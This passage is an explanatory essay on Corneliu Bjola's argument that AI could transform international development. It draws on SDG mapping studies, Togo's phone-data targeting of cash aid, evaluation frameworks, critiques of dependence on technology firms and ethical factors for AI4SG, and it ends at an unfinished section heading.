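# Corneliu Bjola on artificial intelligence for development and the Sustainable Development Goals

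## Bjola's article and its central argument

Corneliu Bjola is Professor of Digital Diplomacy in the Department of International Development at the University of Oxford. In 2021 he published an article on what artificial intelligence (AI) might do for international development, the field that studies and tries to reduce poverty, disease and other problems of poorer countries. In *AI for development*, Bjola (2022) argued that AI could radically transform both the theory and practice of the field, and named four things researchers would have to learn.

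*Oxford Development Studies* published the article online on 3 August 2021 and then in its January 2022 issue (volume 50, issue 1, pages 78–90). Some later authors use the online date and cite it as Bjola (2021). Only subscribers can open the full text, so this account of his views relies on the abstract and one other passage quoted by two critics.

Bjola usually writes about diplomacy rather than development. According to the University of Oxford's profile page, *Corneliu Bjola*, he took his doctorate at Toronto, heads the Oxford Digital Diplomacy Research Group and studies how digital technology changes diplomacy, including negotiation and efforts to counter online propaganda. He co-edited *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Diplomacy* (2024) and has run training for foreign ministries, including those of Honduras and Georgia. The page lists more than two dozen of his journal articles, one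 of which deals with AI for development. His other recent work on AI concerns diplomacy, such as how governments might use AI in a crisis.

### The goals and the labels

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals, divided into 169 narrower targets, that the member states of the United Nations adopted in 2015 to be met by 2030. Goal 1 is to end poverty. Target 14.1, under the goal for the oceans, is to prevent and significantly reduce marine pollution. Because the goals cover subjects from hunger to the quality of public institutions, researchers often use them as a checklist for what a new technology could contribute.

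The technology is mostly machine learning. Older AI systems followed rules of the form "if X, then Y", as Thapa (2024) notes in *Developing AI for development*, a World Bank feature. In machine learning, a programmer supplies examples instead. Suppose a researcher wants to track the spread of deserts. She gives the computer satellite images on which people have already marked the type of vegetation. The computer adjusts the numbers inside its model until its labels match theirs as closely as possible. It can then label far more unmarked images than a person could. Its labels may be wrong for a new region, so someone has to check them against measurements from the ground.

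AI for development (AI4D) is the use of AI to address problems in low- and middle-income countries, together with the related research and funding programmes. The label is modelled on an older one, ICT4D (information and communication technologies for development), under which donors and companies paid for such things as internet centres and cheap laptops for schoolchildren. Mann and Hilbert (2018) place *AI4D*, their review of 24 case studies, in that tradition. Scholars still disagree about what AI4D means. Toupin and Siad (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for development (AI4D)*, distinguish five perspectives on it, which the website ICTworks lists as developmentalist, economic, international-policy, colonial or extractivist, and decolonial.

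AI for social good (AI4SG) is one of the four keywords of Bjola's article, along with artificial intelligence, the SDGs and machine learning. It is a movement to design AI projects for social benefit, which its supporters often measure against the SDGs. In *Designing AI for Social Good*, Cowls, King and colleagues wrote that people had only a limited understanding of what makes AI socially good, which projects qualify, and how to repeat the early successes. Some critics see the movement as a way for large technology firms to gain influence over development policy.

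### The steps of the argument

Bjola starts by giving earlier researchers their due. They had made good progress, he writes, in examining what AI might contribute to the SDGs and how it might help in particular areas such as poverty, global health, human rights and the environment. He then sets out four lessons for the research still to come. Researchers have to learn:

- how to get access to data from several sources and combine them
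- how to master AI techniques well enough to draw analytical insight from those data
- how to build AI solutions that have a social impact
- how to apply AI to development in an ethically responsible way

The lessons roughly follow the order of a project, from obtaining data to the effects on people. Without records, a team has nothing to model, and even if its model is excellent, a clinic or ministry may never use it. Ethics is the last lesson but cannot wait until the end of a project, because consent becomes an issue as soon as the team collects data.

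Bjola's central claim is that AI could transform the field by prompting people to rethink how data and algorithms "come together to generate insights" into development problems. For this to happen, new tools must lead researchers and agencies to reconsider which data they gather and how they use them. The new combinations of data and algorithms must then yield insights that the old methods missed, and somebody must act on those insights. Any of these steps could fail. Bjola writes that AI "could" do this, and in the abstract he presents no experiment or data of his own. He is proposing an agenda that other people's evidence will have to support or undercut.

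The claim covers identifying, studying and managing development problems. The first two belong mainly to theory. A government that surveys households every few years knows little about poverty between surveys or in districts that the survey teams did not reach. A model that can estimate from satellite images where poor people live may reveal a problem that nobody had recorded. Researchers also use AI for more modest tasks. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which is about AI, used language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek to code and label unstructured data. This changes how researchers work, but to change theory they would have to find something that made them revise their ideas of what poverty is or what causes it.

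Managing problems means deciding who receives aid, where a health service sends its staff, and when an agency warns farmers of a drought. In *Technology for Development*, Björkegren and Blumenstock point to better targeting of aid and credit, drawing on research in Togo among other places, and insist that technology from wealthy countries needs local adaptation. An accurate prediction supports the part of Bjola's claim about identifying problems, but it is weak evidence for the part about managing them until we know that officials acted on it and that people ended up better off than they would have been under the old procedure.

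In a passage quoted by Iazzolino and Stremlau (2024), in *AI for social good and the corporate capture of global development*, Bjola complains that hardly anyone had asked what exactly AI would disrupt in development, how, and with what consequences. Talk of disruption was in fashion, and the World Bank and Credit Suisse had launched a "Disruptive Technologies for Development Fund" in 2018. Iazzolino and Stremlau, who interviewed more than 30 donors, officials, aid workers and technology executives, are severe critics of AI4SG, but they accept his main thesis that AI could change how people identify, study and manage development problems. They disagree over who would direct that change and profit from it, and want the power behind the technology examined, above all that of the large American firms.

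Hopes of transformation were common at the time. In *AI4D*, Wall and colleagues (2021) described an aspiration in many low-income countries to use AI to change the underlying systems of development. These hopes came before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, which made AI a common topic of conversation. Thapa points out that development agencies were familiar with AI before chatbots. Bjola's language of data, algorithms and analytical insight best fits the predictive systems of those years, and the article is not a forecast about chatbots.

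### An early count of what AI might do for the goals

Bjola's abstract does not name the studies that he credits with good progress. One example of such research, which he may or may not have drawn on, appeared the year before. In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) checked whether published evidence showed that AI could help or hinder progress on each of the 169 targets. They knew of no earlier study that had covered them all.

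The ten authors acted as the experts. They assigned each goal to one or more of them, who searched the literature and proposed links between AI and the targets. A colleague who had not taken part in that analysis then reviewed the proposals, and the group discussed them until it agreed. The authors accepted published work on real applications and laboratory trials, reports from bodies such as the UN, and documented commercial products. They excluded media reports and educated conjecture. One published study was enough to establish a link, but they cite several for nearly all targets.

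They concluded that AI might help with 134 targets and hinder 59. There are 169 targets in total, so at least 24 must appear on both lists. One of these is target 1.1, on extreme poverty. Satellite images and AI can help locate poor areas, but AI may also raise the qualifications that employers demand, leaving poorer workers further behind.

Since a single study could establish a link, the authors also graded the evidence. A study that used sophisticated tools and data, addressed the issue directly and allowed general conclusions received a weight of 1. A study with data but limited reach received 0.75, an anecdotal or qualitative one 0.5, and a purely theoretical or speculative one 0.25. For each target they kept the highest weight on either side, so a target supported only by a speculative paper counted as a quarter of a target.

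| Group of goals | AI may help | After weighting | AI may hinder | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society (SDGs 1–7, 11, 16) | 67 targets (82%) | 77% | 31 targets (38%) | 25% |
| Economy (SDGs 8–10, 12, 17) | 42 targets (70%) | 55% | 20 targets (33%) | 23% |
| Environment (SDGs 13–15) | 25 targets (93%) | 85% | 8 targets (30%) | 12% |
| All 17 goals | 134 targets (79%) | 71% | 59 targets (35%) | 23% |

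(The count of eight environmental targets, and the weighted figures for the three groups, follow by subtraction from the numbers that Vinuesa and colleagues report.)

Weighting takes about a tenth off the helpful links and about a third off the harmful ones. The grades measure how well researchers had documented an effect, not how likely it is. According to the authors, harms would be less well documented because AI researchers and companies have an interest in publishing good results, and because harmful effects may take years of study to appear. For the environmental goals, the authors found no strong evidence of harm on any target, which they treat as a gap in research.

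Expert judgement of this kind is useful for mapping a field but weak as a measure of effects. The authors chose, judged and graded the literature themselves, and they acknowledge that the result represents their own perspective and that they may have missed relevant work. Their listed affiliations were all with institutions in Sweden, Germany, Spain, New Zealand and the United States. Their scope was also rather broad. They counted as AI any software capable of perception, prediction, decision-making or a few other functions, and they illustrated the energy demands of advanced computing with Bitcoin, which is not AI. They ruled out conjecture as evidence but kept a grade for speculative references. A different panel could well have arrived at different totals.

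The studies behind the count are a bigger problem for anyone interested in poorer countries. Many used controlled laboratory settings, small datasets or prototypes, and the authors warn against inferring real-world effects from them. They also found only a handful of examples in which anyone had applied AI to an SDG problem in a country without strong AI research of its own. Many of the agricultural systems, for instance, were in wealthy nations. "Help" in the table therefore means that somebody had published a reason to think AI could help somewhere. The table doesn't show how large the effect would be or how likely it is that the country most in need would see it.

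Later evidence on actual use shows a different pattern. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people* (2026) sorted adopted uses by the goals they directly affect. Industry, innovation and infrastructure (SDG 9) accounted for 44.4% of them and health (SDG 3) for 27.2%, while hunger (SDG 2) had 2.3%, climate action (SDG 13) had 0.6% and ending poverty (SDG 1) had none. The comparison is rough, because Vinuesa and colleagues counted targets while the review counted uses, and a tool for farmers or patients may reduce poverty without having that as its direct purpose. Even so, Vinuesa and colleagues had judged that AI could help with every target under the goals for poverty, clean water and energy, and the reviewers found no adopted use directly linked to any of the three.

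## Combining data and learning AI techniques

Togo's cash aid during the COVID-19 pandemic illustrates Bjola's first two lessons, on combining data and mastering AI techniques. Bjola's abstract gives no indication that he used this example, and the main study of it was published seven months after his article.

Togo is a West African country of about 8 million people, more than half of them below the international poverty line. In April 2020, when lockdowns stopped many people from working, the government launched an emergency payment program called Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewé language). The government had no register of who was poor, and the last census, from 2011, had no data on household wealth. The voter roll was only a few months old and listed people's occupations, so the government used it to pay informal workers such as street vendors and taxi drivers, mainly around the capital,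 Lomé. Later that year, the government wanted to work with the charity GiveDirectly to reach the rural poor too, but the money would cover only 29% of the people who registered in the areas it chose.

### From satellite images to payments

*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that selects places first and then people. To select the places, the team used an existing map that estimates the wealth of every 2.4 by 2.4 kilometre square from satellite images, using a model trained on household surveys in neighbouring countries. They averaged these estimates, weighted by population, for each of Togo's 397 cantons (its smallest administrative areas), and the programme began with the poorest 100.

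For data on individuals, the team used records from both of the country's phone companies. This metadata shows when subscribers called or texted, how long their calls lasted, which masts they used and what mobile-money transactions they made, but not the content of their calls or texts. The team used these records to calculate between 857 and 1,042 figures for each subscriber, such as how many contacts they had and how widely they travelled.

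None of these figures is enough on its own to tell whether someone is poor, so the team also needed direct measurements of some people's poverty, which usually come from surveys. AI researchers call such measurements ground truth. In September 2020 the national statistics institute interviewed subscribers by phone, which gave the team 8,915 usable responses. Measuring a household's consumption takes too long to do by phone. In an earlier survey, interviewers had visited 6,171 households, and each interview took about three hours and covered more than 200 items. The team used that survey to develop a proxy means test, a formula that estimates consumption from 12 simpler facts, such as what a household owns. They applied the formula to the phone interviews and used the estimates as the ground truth for each person's poverty.

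They then matched the results to the phone records and trained a model on the pairs, using many small decision trees that each corrected some of the errors left by the earlier ones. To check it on new people, they trained it on four-fifths of the sample, tested it on the other fifth, and rotated until they had tested everybody. The predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the formula, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Much of this came from geography, since the places people called from gave a correlation of 0.35 on their own.

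Finally, the team scored every subscriber. People applied by dialling a free number from any basic phone and entering their voter ID. They qualified if they were on the voter roll in an eligible canton and the model estimated their consumption at below $1.25 a day. Women received about $15.50 a month and men $13, by mobile money. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports that the programme later expanded to 200 cantons and had paid 138,589 people by August 2021.

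### How often the method missed the poor

Exclusion error is the share of people who should receive help that a programme leaves out. If a method selects 47 of the 100 poorest people, its exclusion error is 53%. To compare methods, Aiken and colleagues had each one select 29% of the people in a survey and counted how many of the poorest 29% it missed. They did this for the rural programme, using the phone interviews, and for a hypothetical nationwide programme, using the earlier survey that measured consumption.

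| Method of selection | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, imaginary nationwide programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
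| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | no data | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

(The figures are 100% minus the recall that Aiken and colleagues report.)

In the rural programme, the phone model did better than every alternative the team could test, but still missed more than half of the poorest. Nationwide, a rule that put farm workers first did slightly better than the phone model, and it needs no phone records. The three methods that require information on every household's circumstances also did better, but Togo had no such information in 2020. The figure for the proxy means test overstates its accuracy, because the team built and tested the formula on the same survey, and in real use these formulas become less accurate as they age.

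According to the abstract, the phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with choosing by area. These are relative reductions. The smallest was from 52% to 50%, and the largest from 67% to 53%. The phone model helped most in the rural programme because everybody there already lived in a poor area, so a person's address was a weaker indicator of how poor she was.

The rural figures also depend on a rather weak ground truth. The formula explains about 48% of the variation in consumption across the country, but a version the team built for rural households alone explained only 17%. When the formula misjudges a person, the phone model is marked wrong even if it classified her correctly. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the 53% figure, since the phone model's standing changed little when the team used the formula instead of consumption as the ground truth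 in the nationwide simulation.

Cost matters as well as accuracy, because interviewing every household uses money that could go to the poor. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of identifying poor households in Bangladesh and Togo: phone records, proxy means tests and communities' own judgement. Proxy means tests were the most accurate, but phone records were more cost-effective when a programme's budget was small relative to the number of households it had to screen. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues estimate that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

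### People and countries without records

The table compares only people with phones. In the 2018–19 survey, 65% of people owned one, but only 33% of rural women did, compared with 71% of rural men. Households that gave the interviewers no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, while those that gave one consumed $2.56, so the people missing from the data were poorer on average. Aiken and colleagues found that their model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, but they could test this only on households with phone records, so their error rates did not count women without phones.

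Other people dropped out during the process. About 40% of those eligible tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. For 27% of registrations, the team found no earlier phone activity, probably because people had bought new SIM cards or used spare ones. These groups overlap, so multiplying the percentages would not show how many of the poor received money.

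Data inequality means that some people and countries appear in plenty of records and can make use of them, while others hardly appear at all. Kalle Hirvonen and Jessica Leight of the International Food Policy Research Institute explain how it arises between countries in the institute's *As AI reshapes development research* (2026). In a rich country, tax offices and hospitals produce usable data through their routine work. In the poorest countries, many families eat what they grow and hold their land by custom, and no office records either. For measuring poverty rates, crop yields and children's growth, Hirvonen and Leight see no reliable alternative to interviewers in the field. In their view, satellites and phone surveys can add to this work but not replace it.

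Evidence from Togo supports them. The satellite map depended on household surveys in neighbouring countries, and the phone model depended on a formula from three-hour interviews in people's homes. The surveys also had to be recent. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, precision (the share of selected people who really were poor) fell by 10–14%, nearly as much as the method had gained over choosing by area. More than a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019. People may also change how they use their phones once they know that it affects their chances of getting money. In an experiment in Kenya, Björkegren and Blumenstock found that people could learn an algorithm's rules and adjust their behaviour.

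Yet the supply of surveys has become less secure. The satellite map drew on the Demographic and Health Surveys, which have covered more than 90 countries about every five years, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled a $236.8 million contract for the programme, halting more than two dozen surveys, as Devex reported in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. The Gates Foundation provided a three-year emergency grant in July 2025, but funding gaps remained when experts met in May 2026, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program*.

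Phone data was also much worse at showing whether the aid had helped. Aiken and colleagues randomly assigned 49,083 eligible people to receive the money either at once or months later, and surveyed a sample of both groups before the second had received anything. The money had improved food security by 0.06 standard deviations, mental health by 0.07 and people's view of their own economic status by 0.04. These gains are small relative to how widely people's scores vary, which is what a standard deviation measures. The researchers then tried to find the same effects with machine learning and phone records. According to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, they found no meaningful effect on any outcome with a model built on data from before the payments, and less than half of the gain in mental health with one built on later data.

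Part of the difficulty was that everyone in the trial was poor, which left the model little variation to work with, and that the payments were small. The effects of larger payments may be easier to detect. Aiken and colleagues mention a study of one-off payments of $1,000 in Kenya, in which satellite images gave results similar to those from surveys, though less precise. The Togo trial is good evidence that cash helped, but it does not test the AI selection, because the model selected the people in both groups. Comparing the groups therefore cannot show whether cash helped these people more than it would have helped those selected by an older method.

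### Deep learning and development theory

The Togo research is about practice. In a more theoretical review, published in the *International Journal of Communication* in 2020, Mann and Hilbert tried to connect AI technology with ideas about development. They started from deep learning, a form of machine learning in which a model has many layers, each building on the patterns found by the one below. They paired each of four features of deep learning with a way AI might serve development.

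| Feature of deep learning | What it means | Counterpart in development | One of their cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | The model works out which features of the raw data matter | Solutions that fit local conditions | Advice for Colombian rice growers from local weather and crop data |
| Reuse | Patterns from one task help with another | Expertise supplied from a distance | Face-detection methods that help find malaria parasites in blood samples |
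| Robustness | The model recognises a pattern even when its position changes | Digital copies of parts of the world | Simulations for road repair and design |
| Regularisation | Limits keep the model from learning the quirks of its training data | More detailed knowledge of the world | Prediction of heart disease |

Mann and Hilbert think each pairing is promising on its own but see a conflict between reusing models and fitting them to local needs. Training a model is expensive and mostly happens in industrialised countries, and it is cheaper to sell the same model everywhere than to build one for each place. Poorer countries may then have to adapt to the imported system, an outcome they call "one-AI-fits-all". For example, they say a model trained on cancer cells from hospitals in New York and Berlin could produce dangerously misleading diagnoses in a remote region. They want poorer countries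 to build their own capacity, but data inequality makes this harder. A start-up in Guatemala that wanted to adapt free AI tools to local needs spent much of its time extracting figures from town councils' PDF files. The World Bank likewise argued in its 2026 report that countries must adapt imported AI tools to their own languages and institutions.

Mann and Hilbert's review offers suggestive but weak support for Bjola's claim about theory. They found their 24 cases by following one known example to the next, and they say the sample is not representative and some of the matches are subjective. They present the pairings as metaphors. These can prompt good questions, but they do not explain why a region is poor or why a programme fails there. People also complained about one-size-fits-all development projects long before deep learning. The review gives theorists new terms for that problem and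 a good reason to expect it to become more common.

Hirvonen and Leight see a deeper obstacle, which is that a model can find a pattern without identifying the mechanism behind it. Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained why. They cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, whose models learned to predict orbits accurately but failed at new tasks that required Newton's mechanics. Similarly, calls at night helped Togo's phone model predict poverty, but the model does not show why the two are linked. Hirvonen and Leight allow that more capable AI may get better at proposing explanations, but somebody would still have to test those explanations in places with few records.

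### Who should learn the techniques

Bjola calls for mastery of AI techniques in his abstract but does not say who should have it. In a July 2026 post on the Global Development Institute's blog, Kelechi Ekuma, a senior lecturer at the University of Manchester, discussed what students need. He argues that development studies should above all strengthen its ability to question power, inequality and institutions. He says students should ask who owns an AI system, whose languages are in its data and who answers for the harm it does, but they need not all become AI specialists. He wants to teach them critical AI literacy (knowing what AI can and cannot do, and recognising weak evidence), judgement about local context, ethical reflection, communication and a readiness to keep learning.

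Bjola and Ekuma conflict less than they seem to, because Bjola is writing about future research and Ekuma about the education of a whole profession, most of whose members will never train a model. Ekuma also wants research-methods courses to cover the use of AI in analysing evidence. They would disagree if a department had to choose between a course in machine learning and one in the politics of aid, which Ekuma would clearly put first.

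It is hard to question a system without knowing something about how it works. A student who has never heard of ground truth will not ask whether Togo's formula measured poverty well, and she may mistake a 21% reduction in errors for a reduction of 21 percentage points. Someone who knows only the techniques may report that the model treats men and women alike without thinking to ask who owns a phone. A development team needs both kinds of knowledge, though not necessarily in the same person.

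Hirvonen and Leight challenge Bjola's emphasis on technique more seriously. They write that one researcher using coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex can now analyse data as fast as a small team could two years earlier. They don't object to AI training programmes in poorer countries, but they think such programmes address the part of research that has already become fast and cheap. They would rather donors paid first for surveys, national statistics and posts for local researchers.

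## Social impact, ethics and governance

Bjola's other two lessons are to build AI solutions that have a social impact and to apply AI in an ethically responsible way. In his abstract, he states each in a single phrase, does not define impact or ethical responsibility, and does not mention exclusion, dependence on foreign suppliers or the governance of AI. Other people have proposed tests and conditions for both.

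### From an accurate model to a better outcome

The Center for Global Development (a think tank), The Agency Fund (a funder) and the research centre J-PAL have produced a framework for evaluating AI at four levels. A short account appears in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Harnessing AI for Good Requires a Systems Approach*. This research organisation is helping the Philippine education department to predict which pupils will drop out, in a country where about 40% of children who enter Grade 1 leave school by Grade 10. For a project like that, the four levels would look roughly like this:

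| Level | General question | Question for the school project |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI work? | Do the pupils it flags really tend to leave? |
| Product | Do people use it? | Do school staff open the lists and understand them? |
| Behaviour | Do people act differently? | Do schools give the flagged pupils more help? |
| Outcome | Do lives improve? | Do fewer pupils leave than would have left anyway? |

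An accurate model helps nobody if staff have no time to act on its predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 pupils as likely to drop out, and 80 of them would leave without help. If the school has time to help only 20 of the 100, picked at random, it reaches about 16 future dropouts. If the help persuades one in eight of them to stay, the project keeps about two pupils in school. A perfect model would raise that to 2.5 on average, while doubling the staff time would raise it to four.

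For this reason Innovations for Poverty Action is also working on the department's enrolment records and training its staff to act on the predictions. It learned to be cautious from older technology projects. It evaluated Peru's $180 million laptop programme in 318 primary schools and found that it had either no effect on learning or a negative one. Computer training for more than 1,100 young Kenyans did not raise their employment or earnings. Neither project used AI, but both supplied a working tool without the other things people needed to benefit from it.

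The Frontier Tech Hub, a programme backed by the British government, has drawn a similar lesson from nearly a decade of pilots in poorer countries. *Lessons from the frontier of AI in international development*, from Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), summarises four newsletters by the Hub. It says that in these pilots "the breakthrough was rarely the algorithm". Success depended more on good data, on infrastructure that could support the tool and on whether the people affected were represented in the data. For example, the designers of ALICE, a Brazilian system that looks for suspicious government purchases, made it flag only as many cases as human auditors could realistically follow up.

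The Hub also warns about duplication. In 2008 Uganda had more than 80 pilots of mobile health applications. None reached national scale or shared data with another, and in 2012 the government halted such pilots until it could set common standards. The Hub's lessons come from experience rather than impact evaluations, and it is partly judging its own portfolio, but the lessons agree with what Innovations for Poverty Action found in its trials.

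Evidence about outcomes is still rare. The World Bank found in its 2026 report that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Farming has better-documented cases. In the Indian state of Telangana, farmers changed their plans after receiving AI weather forecasts. Some raised their spending on the farm by as much as a third, and others saved up to $560 each. These are the upper ends of the ranges, so the typical farmer gained less. The Bank says definitive evidence of better services or faster growth at scale is hard to find.

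Some people think waiting for such evidence is a mistake. In *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, the blogger olihanney argues that AI is changing too fast for economists to rely heavily on its current effects, even if they measured them accurately, and calls for more speculative research and planning. This is a fair point about national strategy, since a three-year trial may test a tool that nobody uses any more. It is less persuasive for a ministry deciding whether to buy a particular product, because the ministry can at least check whether its staff use the product and act on its output.

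### Whether AI relaxes the right constraints

A project could pass all four tests and still do little to make a country richer. *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), an essay by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, explores this possibility and considers three explanations of why poor countries stay poor: geography, institutions and trade.

AI looks most useful for problems tied to geography, such as tropical disease, heat and poor soil. It can help health workers diagnose tuberculosis, speed up the breeding of hardier crops and improve weather forecasts. But people's lives can improve without the whole economy becoming more productive. M-Pesa, the East African mobile-money service, reduced poverty and helped families cope with shocks, yet the evidence that mobile money raised productivity across the economy is much weaker.

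AI could strengthen or weaken institutions. A well-run state might use it to collect taxes and detect fraud, while an authoritarian one might use it to watch its citizens. If surveillance becomes cheap enough, an authoritarian government can stay in power without providing good schools or roads. Demand for the minerals in AI hardware may also enrich the rulers of badly governed countries.

Rethink Priorities is more pessimistic about trade. The most reliable way for a poor country to catch up has been to move workers from farms into factories set up by foreign firms seeking cheap labour. If AI lets those firms automate cheaply in rich countries, they have less reason to come. So the constraints that AI most clearly eases may not be the ones holding poor countries back.

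The World Bank is more hopeful. According to *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the press release for its 4 August report, generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It could make another 16.2% of jobs in developing economies meaningfully more productive. Because these figures describe existing jobs, they do not address Rethink Priorities' worry about trade, which is mostly about factory and office jobs that might never arrive. The Bank itself reports growing pressure on countries that run call centres and back offices for foreign companies.

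The two organisations also differ over skills. The World Bank sees a shortage of doctors, agricultural advisers and capable officials as one of the main things holding poor countries back. Training enough of them can take generations, and AI could spread some of their expertise much sooner. Rethink Priorities counts trained workers among the things a country needs before it can make good use of AI. Both can be right. A nurse with a diagnostic tool may be able to read an X-ray where there is no radiologist, but she still needs electricity for the machine and drugs for the patient.

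Rethink Priorities bases its argument more on economic history and theory than on measured effects of AI, and economists have long disagreed about which constraint matters most. The argument gives good reason to doubt that better tools will automatically bring growth. It is a weaker objection to Bjola's thesis, because a government could change how it identifies, studies and manages problems without attracting any factories.

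### Dependency and the power of technology firms

Some critics of AI4SG, the movement to design AI for social benefit, object to the movement itself as well as to its weaker projects. Iazzolino and Stremlau argue that large American firms such as Google, Meta and Microsoft use it to shape development policy and to extract rents, meaning income that a firm earns because it controls something others cannot easily do without.

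Iazzolino and Stremlau begin with an idea from the anthropologist Tania Murray Li. When experts describe a problem as technical, they also decide who is qualified to solve it, and they usually leave politics out. For example, a ministry that thinks farmers are hungry because they lack forecasts will call a forecasting company, but that company has little to offer a ministry that thinks they are hungry because a few families own the land. Iazzolino and Stremlau say that AI4SG encourages technical diagnoses, and that removing politics from a decision is itself a political act.

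They see firms gaining influence in three ways:

- Policy: firms help to shape the rules for their own industry, partly by advising governments through trade associations, international organisations and think tanks.
- Infrastructure: they build networks and platforms that they own, which bring them more users and more data.
- Datafication: they turn people's activities into data and use it to make predictions, including for aid organisations that want to act before a crisis.

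Once a state relies on a firm's services, the firm has power over it. Iazzolino and Stremlau contrast this with an earlier period, when companies such as IBM supplied computers to African governments without presenting the sales as development. Governments could still use the equipment for bad ends, as apartheid South Africa did. In their view, firms now describe the expansion of their business as a public good and act as intermediaries between citizens' data and the state.

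Signs that technology firms have access to UN officials are easy to find. The 2025 AI for Good summit programme from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, includes a lunch described as an invitation-only gathering of senior UN officials. The listed guests include two Microsoft executives and one from LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Such access does not prove influence, however. Iazzolino and Stremlau's interviews, mostly about Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa, are good evidence of how firms and donors think and present themselves. They are weaker evidence of how much rent the firms collect, or of what governments would have done without them.

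Defenders of AI in development point to its benefits. The World Bank reports that Kenya's judiciary uses AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, which has helped reduce a large backlog. It also sees an advantage in the industry's concentration, because a handful of companies have already spent billions on the most advanced models and a poorer country can adapt one without paying to build its own. But these benefits do not refute the critics, since a farmer can gain from a forecast while her government becomes unable to replace the company that supplies it.

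A better test of dependence is whether the government could leave its provider. Innovations for Poverty Action says that the Philippine education department will own and run its dropout system, so dependence is not inevitable. Open models also help countries avoid dependence because developers can download and change them. The Bank cites Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia as projects that adapt such models to local needs. However, two of the open models it recommends, Gemma and Llama, come from Google and Meta, and it finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. If the companies stop releasing open models, countries can keep the old versions but may fall behind.

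The World Bank accepts that dependency is a risk, and on its page for the report it advises countries to make sure that their systems work with several platforms and providers. Rethink Priorities adds that if a country relies on foreign AI for health information, finance or farm data, its supplier may use that reliance to win favourable policies. So people who are much friendlier to AI than Iazzolino and Stremlau share their concern about dependency. Their stronger claim, that AI4SG serves mainly to give the firms legitimacy, is harder to establish because some projects have no large American firm in charge.

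This dispute helps place Bjola among the five perspectives that Toupin and Siad distinguish in *Artificial intelligence for development (AI4D)*. The developmentalist view treats AI as a way for poorer countries to catch up and modernise. The economic view, which African states, businesses and civil society have taken up, stresses future opportunities. The international-policy view ties AI to agreed aims such as the SDGs. The colonial or extractivist view holds that AI repeats old forms of oppression in new ways. The decolonial view starts from Latin American, African and Indigenous approaches.

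Bjola seems closest to the international-policy view, since he begins with how AI contributes to the SDGs. His talk of radical transformation is also partly developmentalist, though his abstract does not mention catching up with richer countries. This placement is an inference, as he does not describe himself in these terms. Iazzolino and Stremlau are closer to the extractivist view.

### Seven ethical factors

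Bjola's phrase "ethically responsible" leaves open what a responsible project would do. One answer was already in circulation when he wrote. In *Designing AI for Social Good*, Cowls, King and colleagues, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, proposed seven factors that AI4SG projects should respect:

- Falsifiability and incremental deployment: designers state what the system must achieve in a way that a test could prove wrong, and introduce it in stages.
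- Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors: people should not be able to get a better result just by changing the signs that the system looks at.
- Interventions suited to the receiver: the system acts on people's lives in ways that respect their choices and circumstances.
- Explanations suited to the receiver, and transparent purposes: people can find out in terms they understand what the system does and why.
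- Privacy protection and consent: designers respect the wishes of the people whose data they use.
- Situational fairness: designers remove data that would carry irrelevant prejudice into decisions, but keep what they need to include people.
- Human-friendly semanticisation: AI should not take over the work of giving meaning to things that matter to people. A machine might remind a patient with dementia to take a pill, leaving her carer more time for conversation.

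Bjola lists AI4SG (AI for social good) as a keyword, so the seven factors show what ethicists associated with the term at the time, but they are not evidence that he accepted all of them.

Several of the factors are useful in practice. A team that took the second factor seriously would have expected the gaming that Björkegren and Blumenstock found in Kenya. The fairness factor explains why deleting every mention of sex from a dataset can be wrong, since a team may need that information to notice that a phone-based programme misses women.

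The factors can also conflict. Explaining exactly how an aid agency scores applicants lets them challenge mistakes but also makes manipulation easier. The Frontier Tech Hub found that teams often make such trade-offs without noticing. According to FCDO, important ethical decisions can look like changes of scope or feasibility problems. One pilot team considered using facial recognition to give people access to food rations but dropped the idea because of problems with database access. A technical obstacle like this can end a project before anybody answers the ethical question of whether hungry people could freely refuse a face scan. The Hub wants teams to record the reasoning behind such decisions so that later teams can learn from it.

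All seven factors concern the design of a project, so a company could follow every one and still end up controlling a ministry's data. The factors therefore leave much of Iazzolino and Stremlau's complaint unaddressed. This is partly why people have turned from the ethics of projects to the rules that governments and companies set for AI.

### Who makes the rules

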